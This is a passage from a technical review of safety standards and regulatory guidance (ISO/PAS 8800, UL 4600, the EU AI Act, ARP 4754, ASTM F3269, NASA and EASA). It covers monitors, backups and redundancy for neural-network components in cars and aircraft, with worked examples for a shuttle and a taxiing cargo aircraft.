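ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, appeared in December 2024 and supplements both standards. It covers three sources of dangerous behaviour in AI components: insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. On the shuttle, a network that misses unfamiliar pedestrians has insufficient outputs. A bug in the program that converts its training labels is a systematic error, and a flipped bit in the memory that holds its weights is a random hardware error. A developer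 can therefore analyse all three in one framework, though each requires different methods.

The document also covers data, safety analysis, testing and measures during operation. It treats architecture as one of several ways to reduce risk, alongside the choice of model and the development process. Possible measures include redundant or diverse models, monitors that check inputs and outputs, and limits on how the vehicle acts on an uncertain result. Developers have to show that the measures they choose work in their own system.

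For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 does the most to close the gaps in fault models and change control, because it extends the analysis to training data and continues it after the vehicle enters service. But it sets no numerical minimum for the proportion of a network's errors that a monitor must catch, and no numerical limit on the errors that redundant models may have in common. Developers must still show that switching to another configuration is safe.

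A publicly available specification (PAS) is a provisional document. It is normally valid for three years, and ISO can extend it once by up to three more. It must then be converted to another type of document or withdrawn. The initial period for ISO/PAS 8800 ends in December 2027, so experience from current projects could still influence its successor.

### Redundancy in a UL 4600 safety case

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American organisation UL, requires developers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The third edition, from 2023, contains long lists of topics that the argument must address or consider, but it sets no single failure rate for all products and does not prescribe a particular architecture.

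Developers therefore get credit for redundancy only if they can justify it with an argument. If the shuttle's developers claim that lidar protects against the network's mistakes, they have to examine what could make both channels fail and how a hidden fault in the lidar would be detected. This approach suits learned components because the argument can treat a shared training set as a possible common cause of failure, just like a shared power supply. The drawback is that two teams with similar vehicles may present very different evidence, and the result depends heavily on how critically an assessor reads it.

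UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the shuttle, the developers could count how often the network and the lidar program both miss an obstacle that reviewers later find in the recordings. If they had claimed that this would happen at most once in a million obstacles and found three cases in the first 100,000, they would have to revise the argument. This is a good way to detect common causes that nobody anticipated, but it works only after the shuttle has entered service.

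### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Their robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans, so providers can choose whether to use redundancy. The article does not specify how independent the backup must be, how many errors a checker must catch or how quickly the system must switch to the backup. For systems that continue to learn, it requires measures against biased outputs that feed back into later inputs.

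Article 15 would not apply directly to the shuttle. Under the Act, vehicles that need EU type approval remain subject to the existing vehicle regulations, and the European Commission must take the AI requirements into account when it adds rules under those regulations. Under the 2024 text, Article 15 applies directly to high-risk AI in some other products, such as safety components in lifts.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current consolidated text before relying on either pair of dates.

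Article 43 of the Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This rule resembles the change protocol in TR 5469, but TR 5469 permits learning in service only for components that cannot affect the safety function. A provider could therefore satisfy the Act's rule on planned changes and still have no accepted method for showing that a safety-related network stays safe as it learns.

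## Extending the aviation standards

Civil aviation regulators grade an aircraft function by the worst effect its failure could have. The grade, called a development assurance level (DAL), determines how rigorously engineers must develop the function. The table gives the failure probabilities that European guidance for large aeroplanes accepts for each effect.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Accepted probability per flight hour |
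|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | A | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | B | below 10⁻⁷ |
| Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | C | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | D | below 10⁻³ |
| No effect on safety | E | no limit |

As in IEC 61508, engineers calculate probabilities for hardware and rely on the rigour of the development process against systematic failures.

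Engineers assign a level to the function first and then to each item that performs it, such as a program or a processor. An item's level depends partly on the architecture, because a fault in one item may do little harm if another item catches it.

### The patterns in ARP 4754

The main guidance on this is ARP 4754, a recommended practice from the engineering organisation SAE International. Its original edition, from 1996, listed five architectural patterns:

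- partitioned design, in which barriers stop one function from disturbing another
- dissimilar, independent designs that implement the same aircraft-level function
- dissimilar designs that implement the same aircraft-level function, without the word "independent"
- active-monitor parallel design, in which a monitor checks the main element
- backup parallel design, in which a second element takes over when the main one fails

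The Airbus command and monitor pairs resemble the fourth pattern, although their monitor channel repeats the whole calculation.

In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues examine the last two patterns with a neural network as the main element. Without either pattern, the network would have to meet the function's full requirements alone. They consider this acceptable only where those requirements are minimal, because engineers have no agreed way to determine a network's failure rate or show which assurance level it has reached.

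#### Active-monitor parallel design

The monitor disconnects the main element when its output looks wrong, or marks the output as invalid for the systems that use it. This protects against wrong outputs, and assumes that losing the function is less serious than acting on a wrong output. For a level A function, engineers can typically develop the main element to level C if they develop the monitor to level A. This saves money if the monitor is simple, such as a program that checks whether a commanded bank angle is below 30°.

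A range check is rarely enough for a network, because most of its wrong outputs are within the range. The monitor also has to reject outputs produced in parts of the operating domain where the network performs badly, such as low light. Each additional check makes the monitor harder to verify, which reduces the verification effort saved by using one.

Fenn and colleagues compare several places to attach the monitor. If it reads the network's inputs, it must account for how the network turns them into outputs. If it reads the outputs, someone has to define a safe output, and the monitor may lag behind a network that runs on faster hardware. A separate sensor could measure light or visibility and reject the network's output in bad conditions, but only if the developers know which conditions are bad.

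Other researchers object that the main system will always have better perception than its monitor, so they want both to use the same inputs. A dirty lens would then affect both. Some checks also don't require good perception. A light meter, for example, can detect that it is too dark for the network without recognising any objects.

#### Backup parallel design

A backup protects against loss of the function. The main element has to detect its own failure, shut itself down and alert the backup. The 2010 edition, ARP 4754A, allows level A for the main element and level C for a sufficiently independent backup. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing the levels when the main element is a network, with level C for the network and level A for the conventional backup.

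The reversal does not solve the main problem, which is that a network usually cannot report that it has overlooked an object. The backup may also run more often than planned. If the network reports a failure during 1% of its operating time, the backup is in control for 10 of every 1,000 hours, and a program that can only fly straight and level would not be enough.

#### Combining the two

Designers usually combine these patterns, so that the monitor detects the failure and switches to the backup. Under current practice, the monitor and backup would both meet level A and the main element level C. For a network, Fenn and colleagues derive three conditions:

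1. The network itself must meet at least level C, and the designers may claim the reduction only once. If they have already lowered the level because another system can perform the function, they cannot lower it again because of the monitor.
2. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the network may make the monitor fail.

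Physical and software separation can satisfy the third condition. Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can satisfy the first two, and the monitors in the landing study fell far short of the second.

The switching rule can also undermine the monitor's assurance level. Developers test the network to level C to find out where it performs badly. If the monitor switches at the boundaries they found, a level A monitor depends on level C evidence. A similar problem arises if the monitor reads images cropped and rescaled by a program it shares with the network. That program then has to meet the monitor's level too.

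#### Newer patterns

One proposal from the car industry enlarges every box that a detector draws around an object enough to guarantee that it contains the whole object. If each predicted box has an intersection over union of at least α with the true box, the true box can extend beyond a predicted box of width w by at most w(1/α − 1) on either side. For a box 30 pixels wide, that is about 13 pixels with α = 0.7 and 30 pixels with α = 0.5. Adding 30 pixels to both sides triples the box's width. The method can correct a badly placed box but not a missed detection, because there is no box to enlarge.

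Another approach replaces an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value and tolerates more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues think this is unlikely to be acceptable for critical aviation functions, because fail-safe design requires margins for unforeseen conditions.

A third pattern divides the inputs between channels. In an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, neural networks handle most situations and a lookup table handles those in which the networks perform poorly. The networks save a lot of memory. But only one channel covers each situation, so neither protects against the other's mistakes, and the networks' assurance level is not reduced.

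### ASTM F3269-21

*Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), the second edition of ASTM International's standard F3269, is based on combining a monitor with a backup, an approach it calls run-time assurance. The committee wrote the standard for drones but expects that it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems.

| Part | Task | Must it be assured? |
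|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work, for example with a neural network | No |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only data the other assured parts can trust | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and chooses which function is in control | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on the output of the chosen function | Yes |
| Recovery functions | Keep the aircraft in a safe state | Yes |

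"Assured" means that there is enough evidence of an acceptable level of rigour. The standard leaves the level for the assured parts to a safety assessment of the larger system, so a monitor that prevents a large drone from crashing into a town needs more evidence than one that keeps a small drone inside an empty field.

Designers define two sets of limits. The aircraft stays safe within the predefined bounds, and crossing one counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The trigger thresholds lie inside those bounds so that a recovery function can act in time. Designers have to calculate the distance between the two for their own aircraft, much as they would for the Simplex switching rule.

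*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) restates several of the standard's requirements. A recovery function's output must be available at the moment the monitor selects it. Exactly one function may supply the output at any time. Designers must also handle delays, sudden jumps and instability when control passes from one function to another.

Developers can update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which is a major attraction. For example, they could retrain a network every month without changing the monitor or recovery functions. This is sound only if the safety argument does not rely on the network's measured error rate.

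ASTM leaves hardware and software integration to other processes. It lets the input manager accept data from unassured sources after validating it, but if a network's list of obstacles is the only source, the input manager has nothing to validate that list against.

### Applying the standard to a taxiing aircraft

Suppose an unmanned cargo aircraft taxis along a runway at 10 m/s. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a conventional program steers it back. The wheels leave the paved surface when the aircraft is more than 10 metres off the centreline, so the designers choose 10 metres as the predefined bound. The recovery function holds the current heading and brakes at 2 m/s², which stops the aircraft in 25 metres.

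If wrong estimates have turned the aircraft 15° off the runway heading, it moves sideways at 2.6 m/s. It drifts 1.3 metres in the half second before the brakes act and another 6.5 metres while braking. The monitor therefore has to trigger when the aircraft is 10 − 7.8 = 2.2 metres off the centreline. It also needs a limit on the heading, so that the angle cannot exceed 15° before the brakes act.

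| Taxiing speed | Threshold with exact position | Threshold if position may be 1 m wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 5 m/s | 7.7 m | 6.7 m |

A gust of wind could easily trigger an unnecessary stop at 10 m/s, while 5 m/s leaves the designers plenty of room for ordinary deviations.

The monitor can work without a camera by comparing the aircraft's position from satellite navigation with the fixed, surveyed position of the runway centreline. The receiver can also check the satellite data, which Brat and Pai list among the existing uses of runtime assurance in aviation. It needs four satellites to calculate its three position coordinates and its clock error. A fifth satellite can reveal that one signal is wrong, and a sixth can help identify which one.

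When too few satellites are available, the monitor has to stop the aircraft even if the network is working perfectly. Under the standard, the system covers only the conditions in which both the monitor and a recovery function work. If satellite reception is good enough during 99% of taxiing time and the runway is dry enough for the assumed braking during 95% of it, the system covers between 94% and 95% of taxiing time. The rest of the time, someone else has to steer or the aircraft has to wait.

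The designers also have to justify using the network at all, since satellite navigation could steer the aircraft alone. Accuracy would be one good reason, for example if the network's estimates are usually within 20 centimetres. The monitor can be less accurate because it only has to keep the aircraft on the pavement.

The same monitor gives no protection if a maintenance van is parked on the centreline. The van is not in the survey, so the monitor would need a sensor that detects it. A runway edge is much easier to guard against than an object that can appear anywhere.

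### NASA's recommendations

Brat and Pai wrote their recommendations for NASA in January 2023 to inform the US aviation regulator and standards committees. A later NASA memorandum, *Challenges and proposed solutions to development and assurance of autonomy in aviation* (Agogino, 2024), covers a broader subject and is not a new edition of their recommendations.

Brat and Pai say that runtime assurance should be simpler than the function it protects and must not create hazards of its own. Conditions that make the main function fail must not disable the monitor or the backup. On the taxiing aircraft, this would rule out a monitor that used the same camera as the main function. The engineers also have to verify that the backup will operate safely from any state in which the monitor might activate it, and that the conditions in service match those the designers assumed.

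A more critical function may justify more false alarms. This makes sense for the taxiing aircraft, where a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes, but a monitor that often takes control of an aircraft just before landing could cause the accident it is meant to prevent.

Brat and Pai differ from ASTM mainly in how they treat the untrusted function. ASTM offers runtime assurance as an alternative to conventional assurance during development. Brat and Pai require developers to assure the untrusted function as well, because it can interact unexpectedly with the monitor. They point out that ASTM itself tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for poor design, and they argue that finding out whether a design is poor requires applying an assurance process to it.

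An existing military system supports the case for the method, but only for a narrow task. It warns the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and flies the aircraft away if the pilot does not respond. Brat and Pai describe it as an award-winning example of runtime assurance. Because terrain does not move, the system's success is only weak evidence that monitors for traffic or people would work.

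### EASA's concept paper

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) places more weight on how developers build and test the network. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers Level 1 and Level 2 applications. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, defines Level 1 as AI that assists people and Level 2 as AI that automatically makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. These levels describe the human role and are separate from the assurance levels, so a Level 1 system can still be safety-critical.

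The concept paper is guidance, but EASA had already applied its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for features the existing rules do not cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, a special condition from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, also builds on the first of those papers.

#### Limits on assurance levels

Developers have to assess the safety of every AI-based system and identify how its learned components can fail. For now, EASA will accept only applications in which no item inside a learned component needs assurance level A or B. Developers may not lower the level of any item inside a learned component, but they can give different levels to separate learned components.

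A level A function could therefore meet this restriction by using a level C network with a conventional monitor and a conventional backup, but not by putting two level C networks inside one component and claiming level A for the pair. EASA intends to revisit the limit when there is more experience. The caution is justified because networks often fail on the same inputs.

#### Monitoring

EASA distinguishes the conditions in which the learned component works from those in which the whole system works. Suppose a landing aid combines radio guidance, which works day and night, with a network trained only on daylight images. After sunset, a monitor has to detect that the network is outside its operating conditions, and the radio guidance has to take over. If the radio signal also fails, the system has to alert the crew and follow a procedure that keeps the aircraft safe.

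The paper calls for monitoring of three things. For the network on the taxiing aircraft, they could work as follows:

- **Inputs:** the images have normal brightness and resemble the distribution of the training images.
- **Outputs:** the estimated distance from the centreline is physically possible and does not jump between images.
- **Confidence:** the estimated uncertainty is small enough for steering.

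The system must also record the results. EASA acknowledges that monitoring the limits of the domain is much harder for images than for a few numerical inputs. It suggests an out-of-distribution detector as one possible method but does not set a minimum share of errors the detector must catch.

#### Estimating failure probabilities

Where a safety assessment needs numbers, developers should derive conservative failure probabilities from the network's test results. They also have to add a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error rate on known data and its error rate on new data. One way to limit the gap is to test on n independent images that played no part in training. With 95% confidence, the true error rate then exceeds the measured one by at most about

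√(3 / (2n))

With a million images, the margin is 1.2 errors per 1,000. If the network makes no errors in the test, the 3/n rule gives a much tighter limit of 3 per million. But a camera that takes 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour, so even this limit allows 0.2 errors per hour. Developers must then show how many errors in a row it takes to cause a dangerous failure. EASA warns that such error rates are averages and describes the link between machine-learning probabilities and safety analysis as a subject for further investigation.

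The paper is more specific about redundancy than the industrial drafts are. It requires developers who duplicate a function to confirm that they get the expected improvement, for example by checking that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated. The two best detectors in the driving-simulator tests would fail this check if it were applied strictly. A limit on how often both items may fail together would be more useful, because two items with correlated errors can still be safe enough if both rarely fail.

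#### Mitigating the remaining risk

EASA expects that developers will sometimes be unable to explain a network fully or meet every objective for its training. They must then decide whether they need an additional layer of protection. The decision depends on which objectives they have missed, how critical the component is, how much authority the AI has and how much in-service experience there is.

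The usual protection is a monitor on the network's output that disconnects the AI and returns control to a conventional backup. Letting the pilot switch the AI off may sometimes be enough. The protection has to be sufficiently independent of the network, and the safety assessment has to include it. Developers cannot use the protection to make up for an incomplete safety assessment or weak information security.

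This scheme sensibly lets a fallback compensate for what nobody can find out about the network, but not for failing to analyse the system. However, the paper does not specify how much a fallback can compensate for. For example, a developer who has met 80% of the training objectives cannot look up how good the monitor has to be to make up for the other 20%.

### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that turns its approach into detailed specifications. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the article on robustness and redundancy. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Level 1 and 2 systems that learn from data. The clause on risk assessment sorts hazards into five classes, links them to assurance levels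 and requires continuous monitoring, according to 120magl's blog post *Christmas Challenge*. One aim of the proposal is to leave room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

These specifications are generic. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build them into the rules for each part of aviation, including air crew, air traffic control, aerodromes and drone traffic. The proposal had probably not appeared by the September 2026 conference, because EASA's list of recent publications for the conference does not include it. Until EASA adopts it, a manufacturer still needs special conditions or a similar agreement for each project.

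EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, extending its guidance to systems with less human oversight, and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, in which the human may be remote or absent, and covers reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error (EASA (2026)). According to mefby's *EASA AI Concept Paper*, a personal essay, the draft directs the additional layer of protection mainly at such systems. That would fit the risk, because they may have no pilot on board to switch off a faulty function.

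### ARP6983 / ED-324 and the American approach

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly sponsor ARP6983 / ED-324, a process standard for aviation products that contain AI. It was still a draft when Fenn and colleagues described it in 2023. The draft defines learning assurance, a process that covers data, training and verification and was first proposed by EASA. It could give developers an agreed way to show that a network meets level C, which the combined monitor and backup pattern requires.

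The draft said little directly about architecture. Two committee members were among the four people who wrote the 2023 analysis, partly because of the committee's discussions. The analysis recommended a catalogue of architectural patterns and a method for assessing them, and left open whether regulators would accept the process as a means of showing that an aircraft meets the rules.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and to rely on industry standards where possible. EASA also uses industry standards, but it is writing its own detailed specifications because the EU must take the AI Act's requirements into account in its aviation rules.

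The American documents differ among themselves about the network, and NASA's recommendations are closer to EASA's position than to ASTM's.

| Question | ASTM | NASA | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers assure the network? | Not by conventional methods | Yes | Yes, through learning assurance |
| What is the fallback for? | An alternative to assurance during development | An additional layer of protection | Covering gaps in explanation and learning assurance |
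| How good must the monitor be? | As the safety assessment requires | In proportion to the risk, and never below the network's level | As the safety assessment requires |

This disagreement matters most for a level A function. ASTM permits an unassured network behind an assured monitor, but ARP 4754 would still require level C for that network. A manufacturer that wants approval in both the United States and Europe should therefore assure the network as well. The ASTM approach may be enough for a small drone flying over empty fields, where a crash would probably injure nobody.
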